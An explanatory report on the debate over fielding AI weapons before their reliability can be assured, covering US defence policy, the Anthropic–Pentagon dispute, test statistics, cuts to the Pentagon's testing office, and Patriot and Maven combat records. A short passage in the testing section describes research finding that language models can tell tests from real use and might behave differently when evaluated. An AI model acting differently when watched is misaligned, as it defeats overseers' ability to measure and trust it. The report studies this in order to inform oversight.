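# Whether to field AI weapons that cannot be fully assured while rivals adopt them faster

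## What is the choice, and why does it arise?

Armed forces that buy AI weapons have to decide when to put them into service. They can field them before testing has shown that they work reliably, or they can keep relying mainly on proven forces, such as crewed aircraft, artillery and conventional missiles, while rival states may be adopting AI faster. Weapons fielded early may miss or hit the army's own soldiers in their first battle, but an army that waits may face an enemy whose AI weapons work. The choice has become public mainly in the United States, where the government has ordered its forces to adopt AI quickly and has fought a court case with a company that considers some uses premature.

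These two courses are the ends of a range. An army can give a new drone to a single experimental unit, let it attack only ships in a stretch of open sea, or require a person to approve every strike. It can also buy the weapon and train with it, but allow its use only in an emergency. Proven forces fail sometimes too. Pilots bomb the wrong building and old missiles fail to launch, but commanders know roughly how often from years of trials and combat, and they plan around it. For a new AI weapon, the failure rate is unknown or based on little evidence.

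### The terms

An *AI weapon* is a weapon, or a system that chooses targets for weapons, whose behaviour depends on machine learning. In machine learning, engineers train software on examples instead of writing out all its rules. A drone that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures is an AI weapon, and so is targeting software, even when it runs on a computer far from the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that merges sensor feeds, picks targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

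A *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. A drone operator might pick out a truck on a screen and let the drone fly the last kilometre by itself. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A crew might launch a drone to circle over an area for an hour and attack any radar it detects, without choosing the radar themselves. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same definition in its 2012 Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition unchanged in the directive's 2023 revision.

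Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. A ship's gun that fires on anything approaching above a certain speed can be autonomous while following only fixed rules, and the tank-recognising drone is semi-autonomous if a person picks each tank. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, warned in July 2026 that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

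*Assurance* is evidence-based confidence that a system will do what its users intend, and nothing dangerous, in the conditions where they use it. If a navy tests an underwater drone several hundred times in cold, shallow water and counts its errors, it has some assurance for those conditions but much less for a tropical harbour. An *assurance-limited weapon* is one whose reliability nobody can show to the standard that armed forces normally require before fielding. The hard cases all involve such weapons, because a commander would wait for the results if tests could settle the matter in a few weeks.

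*Deterrence by denial* means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. An island state might buy enough anti-ship drones that a neighbour expects its landing craft to be sunk. *Deterrence by punishment* means threatening to retaliate, for instance with missile strikes on the attacker's ports and factories, even if the defender could not stop the landing itself. *Escalation* is the growth of a conflict in violence or extent, as when a skirmish between two patrol boats leads to air strikes on a naval base. It is *inadvertent* when it results from an act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. *Readiness* is the ability of existing forces to carry out their assigned missions now, given their people, training, equipment and supplies. A squadron of modern fighters without spare parts has poor readiness.

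### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent the Pentagon's leaders and commanders a six-page memo setting out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Hegseth predicts that AI will change the character of war over the next decade. He argues that because commercial laboratories are advancing the technology quickly, the advantage goes to whichever armed force adopts each advance soonest and learns from using it. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. In a weapon, imperfect alignment could mean software that has learned to recognise the wrong thing as a target.

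Several orders in the memo turn this judgement into procedure. Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use across the department within 30 days of their public release, and makes the ability to deliver at that pace a primary criterion for buying them. The target is demanding because each release can be a new system to evaluate. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), engineers cannot patch Claude, Anthropic's AI model, like ordinary software. They train a new model to replace it completely, and the department and outside cloud providers test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

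The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the department's head of research and engineering. The board can waive requirements set by department policy, including tests, but not those set by statute. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers, along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He had already cut the Pentagon's operational testing office in 2025.

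Other instructions have the same effect. The department must measure how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it and what it does for their missions. The memo does not require a similar count of errors or accidents. Military exercises without meaningful use of AI and autonomy are subject to a budget review. Seven "pace-setting projects" each had six months to show a first result to users. One of them, Swarm Forge, looks for new ways to fight with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it).

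Part of this is sensible, because a force that never uses a new tool learns little about it, and a three-year review may end by approving software that everyone else has stopped using. But the memo applies one rule to very different things. Its projects include GenAI.mil, which gives chatbots and similar tools to the department's three million military and civilian staff. An officer can correct a chatbot's bad summary but cannot call back a missile, so the balance of risks that favours speed in an office may not favour it in a weapon. Hegseth does not estimate either risk, for offices or for weapons. The memo also refers to America's existing "lead over our adversaries" in military AI, so the case for urgency depends on how quickly that lead could disappear.

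The push for speed has continued since. In autumn 2026 Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had set deadlines for organizing it.

### An order to do both

President Donald Trump signed a broader order on 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and it demands both speed and assurance. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires them to ensure that every AI technology they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to rigorously test and evaluate it.

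Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is its ability to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A drone built to find tanks in daylight is reliable if it finds them in daylight as often as its specification requires. To be robust, it must also perform acceptably at dusk, in smoke, or against tanks that the enemy has hidden under painted plywood. Robustness is harder to demonstrate because an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers did not think of.

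NSPM-11 sets no passing standard for either property, such as an acceptable failure rate, and no rule for when a model is available now but the evidence about it will take another year. Whether the order leads to caution or haste will depend on the people who apply it, because an official in a hurry and an official responsible for safety may disagree about which tests are "unnecessary". The timetable adds to the difficulty, since Trump gave agencies the same 120 days to change their purchasing so that new models arrive rapidly and to submit standard methods for testing them. The order also requires a yearly review of Directive 3000.09 and, if funding allows, a test range for AI in national security.

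### The case for caution

The best-documented argument against early fielding comes from a supplier, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January memo then made "any lawful use" a standard term for every AI contract.

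*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave Anthropic's reasons on 26 February. Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepts much of the case for military AI. He calls partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and concedes that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objects to using fully autonomous weapons now because today's frontier systems, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He adds that without proper oversight such weapons cannot exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day, and that the guardrails they would need do not exist yet. He says Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and the department did not accept.

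This warning deserves some weight because a company that builds a model knows things about its failures that outsiders do not. But the statement cites no test results. It also concerns large general-purpose models, so it does not settle whether a small program trained for one narrow job, such as recognising a certain class of warship, could be dependable enough. And Amodei does not say what harm waiting would do if a rival fielded such weapons first.

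The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who decides how the military uses the models. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not contest in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Three days later he wrote on X that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize control of operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to ask them to waive one of the company's limits. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied wanting any part in operational decisions and described the company's two exceptions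 as limits on broad areas of use.

The Pentagon's worry about relying on a supplier's AI is serious, because a commander cannot stop in mid-battle to consult the supplier about its terms. Trump addressed a version of this worry in NSPM-11, which requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. But having the right to use a model for any lawful purpose does not help a commander know whether it will work.

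In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also denied that it wanted to use AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. His statement does not rule out a drone that finds its own targets after a crew launches it. Such a drone has had human involvement but is still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

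On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage a national security system. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

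Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts, which reached opposite results. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process, and it noted the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute 2–1 on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the label. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That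 request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The second designation remains in force until the full court rules otherwise.

Neither court had to decide whether an AI model is reliable enough to run a weapon, but two judges raised doubts about reliability at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both suggested that this helped to justify the government's treatment of Anthropic as a risk. Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

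### The questions of fact

Hegseth treats delay as the greater danger. Amodei, for fully autonomous weapons and for the present, treats failure as the greater one. Which of them is right about a particular weapon depends on facts that neither has supplied:

- How much can tests reveal about the way an AI weapon will behave in combat, and how much doubt remains after them?
- How often have the automated and AI weapons already in service hit the wrong target or failed outright, and would people have done better?
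- Are China and Russia really fielding military AI faster than the United States?
- When earlier weapons were new, did the forces that adopted them first fare better than the ones that waited?
- Does a weapon discourage an attack if neither side knows how well it works?
- Do AI weapons strengthen existing forces, or do they take money, people and training time that those forces need now?
- Which is more likely to turn a small clash into a large war, fielding unproven weapons or falling behind a rival that has them?
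- If one state holds back, will others do the same, and could they check on each other?
- Can limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates keep the damage small when it fails, and still leave it worth having?

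## How much can testing show before an AI weapon is used?

Suppose an army tests a new drone 29 times, and each time the drone finds and attacks a tank as required. The army still cannot conclude that the drone never fails. A drone that fails on one flight in 20 would pass all 29 tests about 23% of the time.

### Trials without a failure

Call the drone's reliability R, the chance that it succeeds on any one flight. If the flights are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The testers choose the reliability they want to show and a level of confidence C, often 95%. They then need enough flights that a drone which falls short of the standard would probably fail at least once. At 95% confidence, such a drone should have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect record. The smallest number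 of flights that achieves this comes from the equation

Rⁿ = 1 − C

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon is at least 90% reliable, testers need 29 flights without a failure (ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) = 28.4, rounded up). They need 299 for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. Dividing three by the failure rate to be ruled out gives approximately the same numbers.

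These numbers apply only if no test flight fails. If the test plan allows one failure, showing 99% reliability takes 473 flights instead of 299. An army that requires 299 flights without a failure will also reject many drones that are more than 99% reliable, because a drone has a 90% chance of passing only if it fails no more than about once in 2,800 flights.

The counts also apply to only one set of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, five types of target and three levels of jamming (enemy efforts to drown out radio and navigation signals) make 180 combinations. An army that wants separate proof for each combination needs 180 times as many test flights.

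| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Flights for one combination | Flights for all 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 5,220 |
| 99% | 299 | 53,820 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 539,100 |

No army will fly 53,820 trials of one drone, but test engineers know ways to use fewer. In this example, 20 well-chosen combinations include every pair of conditions at least once, such as fog with heavy jamming. Flying each combination once is a good way to find faults, but it cannot measure how often the drone fails in that combination. Engineers can also pick combinations at random, in proportion to how often they expect to meet each one in war. Then 299 flights without a failure show 99% reliability, averaged across the expected mix of conditions.

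A high average reliability can hide conditions in which the drone always fails. If it fails every time in one of the 180 combinations, such as against rocket launchers in a foggy city under heavy jamming, and never fails in the others, its reliability is 99.4% when all the combinations are equally common. There is a 19% chance that 299 random flights will never include the bad combination, and an enemy who discovers it will try to fight under those conditions.

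How much proof is enough depends on what happens when the weapon fails. If a cheap drone flies into the ground, the crew can launch another, so 90% reliability may do, and most armies can afford the 29 test flights needed to show it. If the drone attacks the army's own soldiers, 90% is far too low. An army with 10,000 reusable drones that each fly 100 times will make a million flights. To expect no more than one such attack, it needs a rate of one in a million or lower. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million flights without such an attack.

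Aviation engineers faced this limit on testing long before machine learning. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described it in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for an airliner's most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Running one copy of the software for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take more than 11 years, and reaching 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take three times as long.

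Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found a similar limit in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, they can give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Evidence from careful design or similar older programs helps, they argued, but not nearly enough to meet the most demanding standards. Weapons may need to come close to an airliner's standard of reliability in not attacking the wrong people, though most don't need it for hitting their targets.

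### Why the formula flatters AI weapons

The formula depends mainly on the assumption that test flights are a fair sample of flights in war. This is often roughly true for older weapons, because engineers understand why a missile works and can judge which changes of weather or terrain matter. With machine learning, engineers often lack that understanding and can't judge which changes matter. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, warns that "traditional comprehensive testing approaches are no longer feasible for many AI components".

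The guidebook's reasons mostly concern whether one test result predicts another. A small change in the input, such as a different angle of sunlight, can change a model's output. An image-recognition model may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers generally cannot interpret by inspecting them. Its behaviour also depends in complicated ways on its training examples. If every tank in those examples stood on gravel, the model may have learned to look for gravel, and tests on a range with gravel roads would not reveal this.

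An advantage of software is that testers can run it thousands of times in an afternoon on stored pictures or in a simulator. This helps them find faults, but they can easily overcount the trials. Three hundred frames from one video of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300. Simulators are also limited because they contain only the kinds of smoke, decoys and interference that their builders thought of.

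Uncrewed weapons also allow rougher tests. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-range safety rules for these weapons, because a crashed drone costs money but does not kill a pilot. Looser rules would let testers push a drone until it fails and learn its limits.

An enemy makes the test sample even less representative of combat, because it can collect wreckage, watch which vehicles the drones ignore, and paint its own to match. The success rate that testers measured in March may then be wrong by June, even if the drone hasn't changed.

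Updating the model is the obvious way to counter such tricks, but each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. At five flights a day, 299 flights take 60 working days, or 12 weeks. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the testers finish at about the time the next version arrives. Hegseth wants general-purpose models in use within 30 days of release, and testers would have to fly ten times a day to finish testing a weapon built on one of them by then.

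The old results still have some value if the new version closely resembles the old one and passes the same tests. But improving a system in one respect can make it worse in another. Retraining the tank-finding drone to cope with fog, for example, may leave it performing worse in the desert. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that existing methods of making AI more robust tend to involve such trade-offs, and that nobody can guarantee a system based on probabilities will behave exactly as intended.

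A further problem with large general-purpose models is that they may recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people, and models have become much more capable since. A model that can spot a test may not behave differently in one. But if it does, more trials will not expose the difference, because the model can recognise those too.

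This concern applies mainly to software that uses a large model to plan operations or choose targets. A small program trained only to recognize tanks is unlikely to be able to distinguish a test from real use. It can still perform better on the range than in the field if it has learned to rely on incidental features of the range, such as the gravel.

### One fault in every copy

So far the failures have been separate events. But every copy of an AI weapon may run the same model. If so, a defect in the model is a *common fault*, which all the copies share and which can make many fail together.

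If 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, 10 will fail on average, and the number will nearly always be between 2 and 20. A commander who needs 1,000 working drones can allow for these failures by launching a few dozen extra.

Now suppose that the drones instead share one fault, which has a 1% chance of appearing on the day of the battle. The trigger might be an unfamiliar jamming signal or a new pattern of camouflage. The average number of failures is still 10 (1% of 1,000), but either no drones fail or all 1,000 do, along with the spares. An army that compares the two fleets by their average will rate them as equal, although only the second has a serious chance of losing every drone at once.

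Faults shared by every copy of a model change what counts as a trial. If an army launches 300 drones on the same morning against the same targets, it has tested 300 motors and 300 batteries, but it has tested the shared model in only one set of conditions. To show with 95% confidence that a shared fault will appear on fewer than 1% of battle days, the army would need 299 test days without the fault appearing, across conditions as varied as those of war. Even this assumes that the trigger appears by chance, but an enemy who has found it can save it for the day when it would do the most harm.

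Buying two different models from two companies probably helps, but the models may have learned from similar pictures and so make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem with ordinary software in 1986. They had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Butler and Finelli drew on such results to argue that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separate versions to claim a very low combined rate.

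Proven weapons also have faults that many units share. A bad batch of fuses, for example, can disable every missile that contains one. But armies have usually had years to discover these faults, and they have not had that long with a replacement AI model that its developer supplied last month.

### What the Pentagon's procedures require

The Pentagon's testers know about most of these difficulties. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets out how to run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In an operational test, the people who would use a weapon in war try it under realistic conditions. Developmental testing comes earlier, while engineers are still designing the weapon.

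Under the manual, testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the training data, and it must include unfamiliar situations. Without this rule, a company that knew the test would include 40 pictures of a certain rocket launcher could train its model on that launcher and get an excellent score that would be useless for judging how the model handles other targets.

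Testers must also try the tricks an enemy might use, such as disguising targets or corrupting the data from which the model learns. They must find out whether operators can predict what the system will do, and notice and react when it does something unexpected. Evaluation continues after fielding. Programme managers must define which changes will trigger new tests, and testers must help monitor the weapon in service, for example with automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version.

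The measures of success include accuracy, precision and recall, and the differences between them matter a great deal for a weapon. For example, a drone might inspect 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks, and correctly identify 9 of the tanks but also mistake 10 of the other 990 vehicles for tanks. Its accuracy, the share of all vehicles it labels correctly, is 98.9%, which a seller could truthfully advertise as 99%. Its recall, the share of real tanks it finds, is 90%. But its precision, the share of supposed tanks that are tanks, is only 9 in 19, or 47%. If the drone attacks everything it labels a tank, more than half of its attacks will hit something else.

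The manual leaves the passing mark to each programme's requirements. That is reasonable, since a decoy and a missile interceptor need different standards, but officials in a hurry can choose a low mark and still follow the procedure.

A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes models such as Claude, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Both were to be added once test methods had matured. The developmental testers' guidebook also leaves generative AI for later editions. Hegseth's strategy gives priority to the newest general-purpose models, so the Pentagon's most detailed test procedures cover an older kind of AI than the one it is adopting fastest.

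The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives non-binding advice on testing machines that act on their own in the physical world. It acknowledges that "black box" components will perform in unknown ways in situations that nobody has tested, and it recommends combining several kinds of evidence. These include assurance cases, which are written arguments linking each safety claim to the tests or analysis behind it; mathematical proofs about parts of the software; and runtime assurance, in which a simpler program takes over when the system leaves set limits. The guidebook also points out that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety towards designers, developers and testers, because no driver or pilot is there to correct a mistake.

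Testing an AI weapon properly depends on testers knowing that it contains AI. CNAS recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts use AI techniques that are hard to assure, so that users and testers can avoid "hidden AI".

### Who is left to do the testing

Procedures like these take many people, and the Pentagon has cut back the office that checks whether the armed services follow them. The services run most operational tests themselves, while the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on how well the weapons work. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests.

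Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025 in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support, and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, the department presented the change as part of rebuilding the military and making it more efficient.

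*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported another reason for the cuts. Some people familiar with the decision said it was at least partly triggered by the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile shield. The official reason could still be partly right, because an office that checks other testers' work may well repeat some of it. But the department has not shown how it reached that judgement. Congress asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

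The most thorough account of what followed is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Its tables show 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the department has reversed about a quarter of the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the starting number at 82 civilians, while a letter to Hegseth of 12 August 2026 from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also signed by Representative Donald Norcross, gives 126 posts.

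Over the same period, the office cut its oversight list from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Its figures cover all kinds of weapons and do not show how many of the dropped programmes use AI.

The officers who review individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They had also lost access to test data for about two months when the department halted a support contract. These officers have an interest in a bigger office, but GAO itself concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It also found that the changes had streamlined certain processes. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth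 had put in charge, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing.

Fast-moving projects get the least oversight. The Pentagon's quick route for prototypes and urgent purchases, the "middle tier of acquisition", suits new drones and software well. Citing GAO's findings, the Office of Senator Warren noted that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to increase that oversight. Some of the reviewing officers feared the services could use the route to avoid operational tests.

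A separate Pentagon group for responsible AI, which helps develop test methods and safeguards, is also small. It had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because staff were busy with other matters, including guidance on generative AI.

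When the Pentagon cannot test a model thoroughly itself, it has to rely on the vendor. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the department already relies on vendors' benchmarks for general-purpose models, and that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale required. Even an honest vendor benchmark can mislead, because the company chooses the tasks, wants the sale, and probably lacks the classified images and enemy tactics that would make the test realistic. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, date from 2024.

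Kane and Chaudhry are advocates (Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI). They want the Pentagon to speed up one kind of approval and protect another that people often confuse with it. Security accreditation establishes whether software is safe to connect to a military network. It can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model, and they would make it much faster. Capability evaluation establishes whether the model does what the vendor claims, and they would keep it as an independent check that cannot be waived to meet a deadline. They propose testing target recognition against human analysts on classified data and repeating the tests for each new version. If they are right, the Pentagon could save months without giving up any evidence about whether a weapon works.

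Congress has tried to expand testing capacity through its 2026 defence law, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. The law also authorised a protected environment for testing AI and a team to evaluate it, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for both and had set up neither.

Since then outsiders have lost an important source of information. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's annual reports, which describe the faults found in major weapons, from the office's public website. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is plausible, since AI is good at combining scattered facts, but the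 law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and the public had been able to read the reports for years. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, found that the files were still reachable on 17 August although the links were gone, and posted its own copies.

GAO's next audit, *Artificial Intelligence* of 14 October, recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staffing needs of its responsible AI group and define how its council should work and how often it should meet. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

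## How have automated and AI weapons performed in war?

Armed forces publish how many targets they strike far more readily than how many they struck by mistake, and they rarely publish how well people did the same job before automation. The fullest record comes from the Patriot air defence system in Iraq in 2003. Patriot followed fixed rules, so it was automated but not an AI weapon. Its crews still had to decide how far to trust a machine that was usually right, as users of AI weapons do now.

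### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot air-defence missile battery fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounted in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers a lower and much more crowded part of the sky. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

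That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception, so the crews switched to automatic. Despite reported near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very confident in the system. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but he persuaded nobody.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to pick out a few enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by their own side's aircraft. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of the interceptions successes and the ninth a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

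The first was a British Tornado jet. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers did not fully fix the problem and that information about it did not reach the crews' training. The electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft also worked very poorly during the war. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since the same weakness had appeared in many exercises.

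After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker, searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

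Both losses involved software and human errors. The crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system "without question", an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley put most of the blame on earlier decisions about design, training and staffing, because the operators had largely done what the Army taught them.

The Patriot's error rate can be measured per engagement or per flight. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 flights, that is about one loss in 20,000, which is closer to the risk a pilot took by flying. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 batteries in the field, there were probably millions of occasions on which a Patriot could detect a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of error on each was enough to kill people.

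Whether people would have done better depends on the target. No crew could have intercepted the ballistic missiles by hand. Against aircraft, the older semi-automatic method would at least have required someone to authorise each shot. Patriot's crews trusted their system too much, but people can also shoot down the wrong aircraft by misreading good data. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) recounts that investigators concluded the ship's Aegis air defence system had worked as designed and the crew had misread it under stress. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when the ship's own data showed it climbing.

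After the two shootdowns, the Air Force also barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The coalition lost most of the use of its Patriots, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give that approval. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. In a briefing on the losses, the Army told units to operate the system manually and make "every effort" to avoid autonomous firing, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley noted in 2017 that it had not substantially lengthened the training.

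### Maven, from the 2024 test to the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, helps choose targets, and people approve the strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the sequence. Image-recognition models search live video from drones and satellites and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user checks the label and selects the target. The software then uses distance, time and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. Large language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, help analysts search reports and look for patterns.

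The only public comparison of Maven with people is from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson wrote that year that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. CSIS says Maven has by all accounts improved greatly since then, but the Pentagon has published no newer score to show by how much.

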